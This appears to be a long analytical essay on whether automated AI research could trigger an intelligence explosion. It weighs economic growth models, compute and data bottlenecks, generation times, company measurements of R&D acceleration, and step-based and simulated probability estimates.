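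The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. This probably matters less than it seems to, because at 0.89 the formula above still allows research effort to rise to about 270 times its starting level. A σ near zero would matter far more, because research effort could hardly rise at all. Taken literally, though, it would mean that a company gains almost nothing from having more or better minds choose its experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the salaries that AI companies pay.

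Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the compute for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand tests. A fixed reduction in test size doesn't remove the bottleneck, but a continuing one would, because researchers could run more and more useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that more research could plausibly improve these predictions. They add that more efficient training does not solve the problem by itself, because it helps the experiments and the full-sized runs equally.

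Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to learn more. Companies could ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling only the researchers would help little, a bottleneck is likely. Until someone collects such answers, any estimate of r that ignores experimental compute is probably too high, by an unknown amount. That includes the estimate of 1.07 from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

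### Improvements that need ever larger training runs

Fixed compute could also hold back progress by making new methods less valuable. Researchers usually treat algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier that is the same for training runs of every size. On that assumption, the efficiency of language model training rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components each saved less than half the compute. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the previous standard kind of network. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together gave only a 7.9-fold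 gain in small networks. Including published estimates for other inventions, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain appeared in larger networks. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between network size and the amount of training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes explain 88 percent of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. In small training runs, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have delivered.

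If this is right, part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions came from using a few inventions with ever more compute. The measured rate of progress then depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Estimates of r that rely on comparisons like the one with LSTMs would be too high for a company whose compute had stopped growing.

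Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100 and A is 50, C is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. A million automated researchers could raise A to a billion, and C would stay at 10,000 until somebody built more data centres. Under the usual assumption that C = A × T, the same increase in A from 100 to a billion would have raised capability ten-million-fold.

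They also explain that the past might be a poor guide because companies expected their compute to keep growing, and so looked for methods that would work well at larger scales. Companies had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to do so. Companies also don't have a collection of brilliant designs that only need more compute, as the extreme case might suggest, because nobody could have tested such designs.

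The evidence relies on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, while leading models have many billions. The result depends heavily on how well the LSTM would have performed at sizes that nobody has tested as carefully. Anson Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in records of past models and reported in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little. The new experiments compare designs under controlled conditions, which is impossible with historical records, but they don't cover the reasoning models and other advances since 2023.

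Even if the scale effect is as large as it appears, a company with fixed compute might not run out of improvements. With the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, replacing an LSTM with a Transformer would have brought a gain of several hundredfold at once, with no new chips. A company that already has huge data centres would benefit fully from the next invention of that kind. But its old inventions would no longer become more valuable automatically, as they do when compute grows. Its progress would therefore depend on rare new designs and would probably come in jumps.

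Those designs may be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test and become valuable only in a large one. But their own method may partly solve this problem. They trained small networks of several sizes, compared the trends, and estimated that the Transformer's advantage at the scale of 2017 was about 77-fold, fairly close to an earlier estimate of 60-fold. An automated researcher could use the same method to find promising designs without doing a full-sized run each time.

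### Data and tasks that resist automation

Language models learn from text, and people write a limited amount of it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge made the stronger claim, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". In his view, many of the gains credited to better algorithms came from better training data. Some of the improvement came from filtering out bad web pages, and some from examples and exercises that companies spend large sums to have made. If he is right, a million automated researchers might have little left to do once they had cleaned up the existing data.

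The measurements give his claim only limited support for the years before 2024. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could identify fell short of the estimated 22,000-fold total by a factor of 6.5. Even if better data explained that entire gap, it would account for only about 19 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. However, they did not test any datasets themselves, and they cite a large comparison in which one newer dataset cut the compute needed tenfold. Data may also have become more important from 2024 on, because the later stages of training have grown and depend heavily on specially made exercises.

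Better datasets also come from research, which AI can help with. A company can filter its web pages well only once, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, but it can keep producing new exercises. In mathematics and programming, a model now attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. AlphaZero learned chess in much the same way. The supply of such data depends on compute and on inventing good exercises, rather than on people writing more text.

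This works much better for some subjects than for others. An AI can change a training program, run it, and see within hours whether a small model learned faster. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive tests in the real world. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make an explosion uneven across subjects than to prevent one. It could still threaten the loop if AI research includes work that no program can check, such as judging which unproven idea deserves a year of effort.

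Cunningham and colleagues show how such a task could turn an explosion into a brief spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a thousand times as efficient raises the total to just under two, and going beyond two requires improving the other stage. A spurt can also end because a method is already close to its limit. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

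A research task that only people can do is a reason to expect full automation later, or never. It should not also lower the probability of an explosion after full automation, because by definition AI can then do every research task at least as well as people can. A method that is close to its ceiling could lower that probability, because it would limit automated researchers just as much as human ones.

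### The time one pass takes

The growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, as though each small gain immediately sped up the search for the next. But a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can benefit from it. Ord calls the time for one pass around this loop the "generation time", by analogy with the time between one infection and the next in an epidemic.

He illustrates its importance with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

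2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computers would therefore become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year. The pace would be absurd even before then, because each doubling requires a new kind of chip, yet the eleventh would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about two minutes.

A lower limit on the generation time prevents speed from becoming infinite. If no doubling could take less than a month, Solomonoff's process would reach that limit after five doublings, a little less than four years from the start. Speed would then double every month. That is still about a 4,000-fold increase each year, so the limit would hardly make the process safe or slow.

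Ord proves that, in a process that advances in separate steps, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every level. So the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep that total finite. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. If those were years, the loop would run about 12,000 times in the first decade, but it would not run infinitely many times by any finite date.

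Under this rule, the size of each improvement hardly matters. In one of Ord's examples, the waits shrink as 1/n, and each pass multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years, but it remains finite at every date. In another example, the waits shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth pass adds only 1/n to capability. This process reaches infinity, but it takes about a century, and capability rises by only about 10 units in the first ten years. Over the next decade, the first process would be more worrying. Whether growth becomes infinite is therefore a poor test of whether it is explosive in practice.

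The feedback loops in AI development have very different generation times. Ord points out that a new way to print chips can take decades, a better method for the main training run takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds. The fastest loops tend to run out of improvements quickly because they change so little of the system. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation times of the important loops can get arbitrarily close to zero.

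Training time is probably the main obstacle for software, since the largest runs can last three months or more. In the worked example that led to a tenfold speed-up in 17 months, the ninth doubling takes only 15 days. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, each run would need to produce a 64-fold gain to keep that pace.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways to shorten the wait. A company can keep improving the same model after its main training run, or it can train more efficiently and so reach a given level of capability sooner. A company whose efficiency had risen fourfold could train its next system in six weeks and still give it twice the effective compute of the previous one. But that system would be less capable than one trained for longer, and Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

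Ord considers it quite plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would begin at the steady exponential pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over and the generation time fell from human towards machine timescales. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would settle at a new, much higher exponential rate. It would finally level off as the system approached some limit on what its hardware or methods could achieve. Growth would be faster than exponential only while the generation time was falling, but that phase alone could compress years of progress into months.

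### How many researchers can work at once

Adding researchers can't always make up for slow steps. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines an attempt to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they can't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and usually repeat this several times.

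The growth equation accounts for wasted effort through λ, but it puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Trammell argues that a project can use only so much research effort at any moment. If a company could coordinate at most 10,000 times its present number of researchers, progress in this example could become at most 100 times as fast, and adding more researchers wouldn't help.

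The ceiling exists partly because some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't finish a single experiment sooner without faster chips or better methods. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and build on each other's results. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, can raise the ceiling. Systems that let teams of AI agents cooperate on a project are an early example.

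Progress after full automation then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the growth equation's usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology under study, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase indefinitely. In this model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion from software alone, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

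Trammell nevertheless expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Like Eth and Davidson, he thinks AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling a great deal when research is automated. Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help, because it doesn't depend on adding more researchers. Hardly anyone has measured any of this. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time to find out when extra agents stop helping.

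### Why measurements can't settle the question

Ord warns that companies cannot confirm or rule out an explosion by checking whether each improvement makes the next one come faster, unless they already know the form of the growth equation. Whether capability reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the process. Returns that are weak now could strengthen later, and strong returns could fade as the generation time reaches its minimum. He still counts accelerating progress as limited evidence for an explosion and slowing progress as limited evidence against one. The mathematics is also extremely sensitive near the threshold, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

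For this reason he suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. Cutting the time between major training runs from a year to a month would be an important change, even if the company's estimate of r were too uncertain to interpret.

These limits lower the probability of growth towards infinity more than that of a dangerous burst. Ord notes that AI could make research ten times as fast with no further acceleration. The world would then go through a decade of AI progress every year and face many of the same dangers.

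## What measurements of AI doing AI research show so far

Nobody can measure the whole future course of the loop, but researchers can estimate how strong it is today. For this purpose, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms. The product is how large a further gain in efficiency each gain eventually leads to, relative to the first:

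return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

### The 15 percent test

The return to research is again r, but effort now covers staff, experiments and AI labour together. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the first term 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, the score rises about 0.065 points for each 1 percent increase in training compute. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. They define capability as e raised to the ECI score, which makes the third term 6.5.

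They have almost no direct evidence on the middle term, the response of effort to capability. Given values for the other two terms, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, to pass the test, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would pass if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

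Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time there was no convincing evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain works out at

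4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent per point. The three terms then multiply to about 0.56. A 10 percent gain in efficiency would eventually lead to another 5.6 percent, then 3.2 percent, and so on, for a total of about 23 percent. The loop would more than double the effect of each improvement and still die out. To pass the test, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

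Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is too high. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and because human work is only part of research effort, making the staff four times as productive raises the total less than fourfold. But 9 percent is an average, and later points probably added more than earlier ones. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

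The threshold could easily be wrong too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the first term becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which a 9 percent response would exceed. But recent growth in AI labour may mean that total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

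Spending also provides a way to estimate the middle term. Data that are now out of date imply that one extra ECI point is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. For a company that spends sensibly, the middle term is that benefit times the share of its research budget spent on running AI. If the benefit is 30 percent, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If it is 15 percent, even spending the entire budget would fall just short. Companies don't publish this share, but the calculation suggests that the loop can't sustain itself while running AI is a minor research expense.

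### Code, reported speed and research output

The most dramatic figures are for code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what an eightfold rise would imply if each line were as useful as before. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic model their output rises to

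8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times its old level

Researchers' output is close to 2.8 times the old level whether coding and other work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If other work is a serious bottleneck, researchers shift their time towards it, and they could have written eight times as much code only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time. If coding can replace much of the other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a speed-up of about five is enough to produce that much code.

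The weak point is the assumption about usefulness. In an early-2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for a figure in the middle of that range, allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a gain of about two. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settles on a gain of roughly 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

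Research also needs compute, so under one rough rule, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up R&D by a factor of 1.77. Replacing 4 with 1.77 in the calculation above gives 3.6 percent per ECI point, less than a quarter of the threshold.

Code volume has since become an even worse guide. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's formula would convert this into a nearly sevenfold gain in researchers' output within a few months of the 2.8-fold gain. More likely, code became so easy to produce that engineers started writing it for trivial reasons.

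Asking people how much faster they work with AI has its own problems. In the same early-2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. People may also use AI to quickly do tasks that weren't worth doing before, which adds little value, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a May survey. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

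Randomised trials avoid these problems, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) quotes a programmer who kept tasks out of a trial when AI could finish them in two hours but they would take 20 hours alone, for fear of having to do them without AI. A trial that excludes such tasks will underestimate how much AI helps.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

A better approach is to measure whether the models are improving faster. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous 18 months, using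 Anthropic's version of the ECI.

Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck preventing further acceleration over the next year.

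This is stronger evidence than any count of code, and the speed-up may be larger than it looks. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, a 1.9-fold rise in the overall pace means that algorithms were improving about three times as fast as before, or by a factor of 28 a year. Either Anthropic's algorithms did improve that quickly or the index exaggerates the change.

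There are some signs that the estimate is exaggerated. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd considers coding by agents more important for starting a feedback loop, so this difference doesn't make Anthropic's index worse for this purpose.

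The 1.9 figure can't be used directly in the 15 percent test either, because it describes the pace of progress rather than research effort. Part of any extra effort doesn't speed up progress, because ideas have become harder to find.

Anthropic would cross its own warning threshold if progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI was plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone would have supported a calmer view, since they fit a pattern of one jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise steady progress, but the unreleased models do not fit it.

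Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude completed 26 percent of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early that year. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI did 26 percent of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the speed would require AI to speed up the other 74 percent as well, or to do useful work that nobody had time for.

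OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79 percent success rate on those checks and a 75 percent failure rate on the code that runs finished models.

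Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task that takes half an hour to explain and check, and must redo it if the agent fails. Delegating saves almost two hours on average at a 79 percent success rate, but only 15 minutes at 25 percent. Because researchers choose what to delegate, the success rate could fall even as agents improve, if researchers trust them with harder work. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration*, says that tasks were getting more complex while success rates rose. It still predicts that overall progress will lag behind such measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

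### Longer tasks and better judgement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. People and AI systems attempt the same tasks, and the time people need measures each task's difficulty. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the leading model of March 2025.

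The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

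Even a perfect measurement of the trend in time horizons wouldn't show that AI is speeding up research. A constant doubling time means steady exponential growth, which people could produce by spending more every year. A shrinking doubling time would also be ambiguous. Todd notes that an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to complete a project of several weeks should also manage one of several months. Horizons could then grow much faster without any change in the pace of research.

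Long tasks with checkable answers also don't cover all of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the same update. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

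One likely cause is that automatic checking makes coding and mathematics much easier to train for. The three measures on which Epoch AI found AI capabilities accelerating were concentrated in those two fields, and it warned that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. The same caution applies to the doubling at Anthropic, because METR found it on well-specified tasks.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms have to feed back into research. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds ten points to a model's coding score, but adds eight points to its judgement score the first time and half as much each time after that. Progress on algorithms could accelerate for years while judgement never gained more than 16 points. Outsiders would see rapid progress in software and mathematics, and slow progress in messier work.

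The evidence is mixed on whether poor judgement would also limit recursive self-improvement. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next research step with those of its staff. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. This is progress in something like taste, but choosing a next step is easier than choosing a research programme. Narrow progress could also have wider benefits, since a system that only optimises benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

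### Picking the low apples

Early gains may also be one-off. Researchers have often noticed that an AI working alone to improve an algorithm soon gets diminishing returns. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty described this in 2026 with an apple-picking model of AI R&D, in which the lowest apples are the easiest to pick and a picker who clears them quickly soon has to reach higher.

Suppose a new model can find only 40 improvements in a company's training code, each worth 1 percent. Together they make training about 1.5 times as efficient, which is a little over four months of progress at the usual rate of tripling each year. If thousands of copies find them all within a week, the company will seem to be in an intelligence explosion. But running more copies of the same model won't find any more improvements, so progress will return to its old pace.

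What happens next depends on whether these improvements help the company build a model that can find more of them. The bursts will grow if the next model finds 60 improvements and die away if it finds 20. One year of faster progress at Anthropic is consistent with either outcome, because coding agents had only recently become good enough to make the improvements that people had left undone. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

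### Observations that should change the probability

An observation should raise the estimated probability of an explosion only to the extent that it is more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 20 percent and sees something three times as likely if an explosion is coming should move to 43 percent. More code, higher spending on agents and longer time horizons are likely either way, so they are weak evidence.

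A direct measurement of how much better models increase research effort would deserve much more weight. A company could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others and compare how much they achieve. If one ECI point repeatedly raised total research effort by 15 percent or more, the self-improvement loop could sustain itself, at least for the time being. Gains that stayed near 4 percent as models improved would count against an explosion in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

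It would also be informative if progress kept accelerating while compute or staff grew more slowly. Compute, staff and AI labour are now all increasing together, so it is hard to tell whether AI could sustain the acceleration alone. If progress slowed as soon as the supply of new chips did, AI labour would look less important than it does now.

A third test is to compare the share of research work that AI leads with how fast models improve. If nothing else holds research back, that share implies a minimum speed-up. At 80 percent, research should be about five times as fast as before, even if people do the remaining fifth at their old speed. If AI led that much of the work at Anthropic and models still improved only twice as fast as in 2024, then compute, judgement or a shortage of good ideas would have to explain the difference. That would be strong evidence for a bottleneck, and it would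 support a sceptic's case far better than an argument about undiscovered obstacles.

Better judgement in models would also raise the probability of an intelligence explosion, particularly if they began to design evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use. It is hard to train models directly for this kind of work, so success would suggest that their skill on checkable problems had carried over to it.

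A lack of public evidence should hardly lower the estimated probability of an intelligence explosion. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can test them.

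## Building a probability from steps and simulations

Even with full access to the companies' data, a forecaster would need a way to turn measurements into a probability. One way is to list every step the event requires and multiply their chances. Another is to build a model of AI progress, run it thousands of times with different plausible inputs, and count the runs that end in an explosion.

### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

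Kruel's 2012 list of premises for donating to the Singularity Institute was an informal version of the step method. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) assigns a probability to every step. It estimates a 0.4 percent chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have deployed widely. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the essay in a contest whose judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent.

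| Step | Chance, given the other steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
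| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The running-cost step lowers the final probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. Better algorithms would have to provide the remaining improvement of at least a thousandfold. They were very unsure how much computation AGI needs, and gave only an 80 percent probability that it needs between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much as the brain.

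This result is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion than it appears. A software-driven explosion needs neither robots nor new chip factories, and removing those two steps raises the product to 1.4 percent. But the list has no step for progress accelerating after automation, which a sceptic would want to add.

Some of the steps also look much easier than they did in 2023. According to Chan and colleagues, AI could then complete only research tasks that take people seconds. The best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that fast learning would require new techniques for simulation or parallel training. In easily checked subjects such as mathematics, models now learn from huge numbers of their own attempts. The computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has been falling about threefold a year,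 not counting better hardware. At that pace, a thousandfold gap closes in about six years. But this trend is for a skill that AI already has, and the computation needed for one it lacks could fall more slowly.

No war, pandemic, depression or law has halted AI development so far. This is weak evidence, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risks of war and regulation to rise as AGI came closer.

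Suppose someone now gives the first two steps 90 percent each and the running-cost step 50 percent. With the other seven unchanged, the product rises from 0.4 to 4 percent. Removing the robot and factory steps as well raises it to 15 percent.

### Why long lists give small answers

Ten steps at 60 percent each give a joint probability of 0.6 percent, while ten at 90 percent give 35 percent. Raising the estimate for each step from 80 to 85 percent nearly doubles the joint probability, from 11 to 20 percent, and nobody can defend a distinction that fine for something that has never happened.

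Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They considered two mistakes that would make such odds too low: treating connected steps as independent, and leaving out alternative routes to the same outcome.

Connections between steps can greatly change the result. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, in which each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of success, or a hard one, in which each has a 30 percent chance. Each step on its own then has a 60 percent chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6 percent. The correct answer is about 17 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is easy, and if it is, all ten steps succeed 35 percent of the time. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the second step has a 75 percent chance once the first has succeeded,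 and the chance for later steps approaches 90 percent as the successes continue.

They defended their estimate by saying that they had judged each step's chance on the assumption that the other steps succeed. In a world on its way to AGI, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and chips to be much cheaper. They also expected regulation, war and engineered pandemics to be more likely in such a world, and natural pandemics less likely. This is the right method, so critics can't dismiss the estimate just by saying that the steps are correlated.

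In an intelligence explosion, success at the early steps makes the later ones much easier. This is the connection that matters most here, and I still think Allyn-Feuer and Sanders underestimated it. They doubted that AI would rapidly speed up progress in cutting running costs, mainly because the energy efficiency of chips is close to known physical limits. That is a good reason to doubt rapid progress in hardware, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could find cheaper algorithms if it learns faster than people do.

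They addressed the worry about alternative routes by keeping the steps generic. They committed firmly only to the claim that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on ordinary silicon chips, which still looks safe. A list of steps to an intelligence explosion would also need to allow for alternative routes. If better software had a 30 percent chance of sustaining an explosion and better chips had an independent 30 percent chance, there would be a 51 percent chance that at least one would work. Someone who listed better software as a necessary step would count only the 30 percent chance from software.

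### Simulating the years after full automation

A simulation avoids some of these problems because it includes the connections between steps. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts when AI takes over all AI R&D. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as able as the researcher but thinks thirty times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume that compute stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. Each run draws its inputs at random from ranges they consider plausible.

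The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the automated researchers start work. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers who considered this scenario gave an average speed-up of 5 for AI progress as a whole. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of all progress, so this means about 10 for software. A simple economic calculation gives 15:

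30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The first factor comes from having thirty times as many researchers, and the second comes from their speed. Speed helps more than numbers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Forethought uses a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

The returns to research effort, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. They raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because nobody could look for ideas that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because the easiest ideas would already have been found. Several of these adjustments are larger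 than the difference between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guessed that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They also listed ways to learn more efficiently than people do, such as studying far more material of better quality. In total, they allowed for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. They describe this input as especially uncertain.

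Software has recently doubled every three months on their measure, so with a speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes 11 days. After that the model uses

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p says how much extra labour helps, with a median of 0.3. At the median values each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. The value of r also falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so every run eventually slows down.

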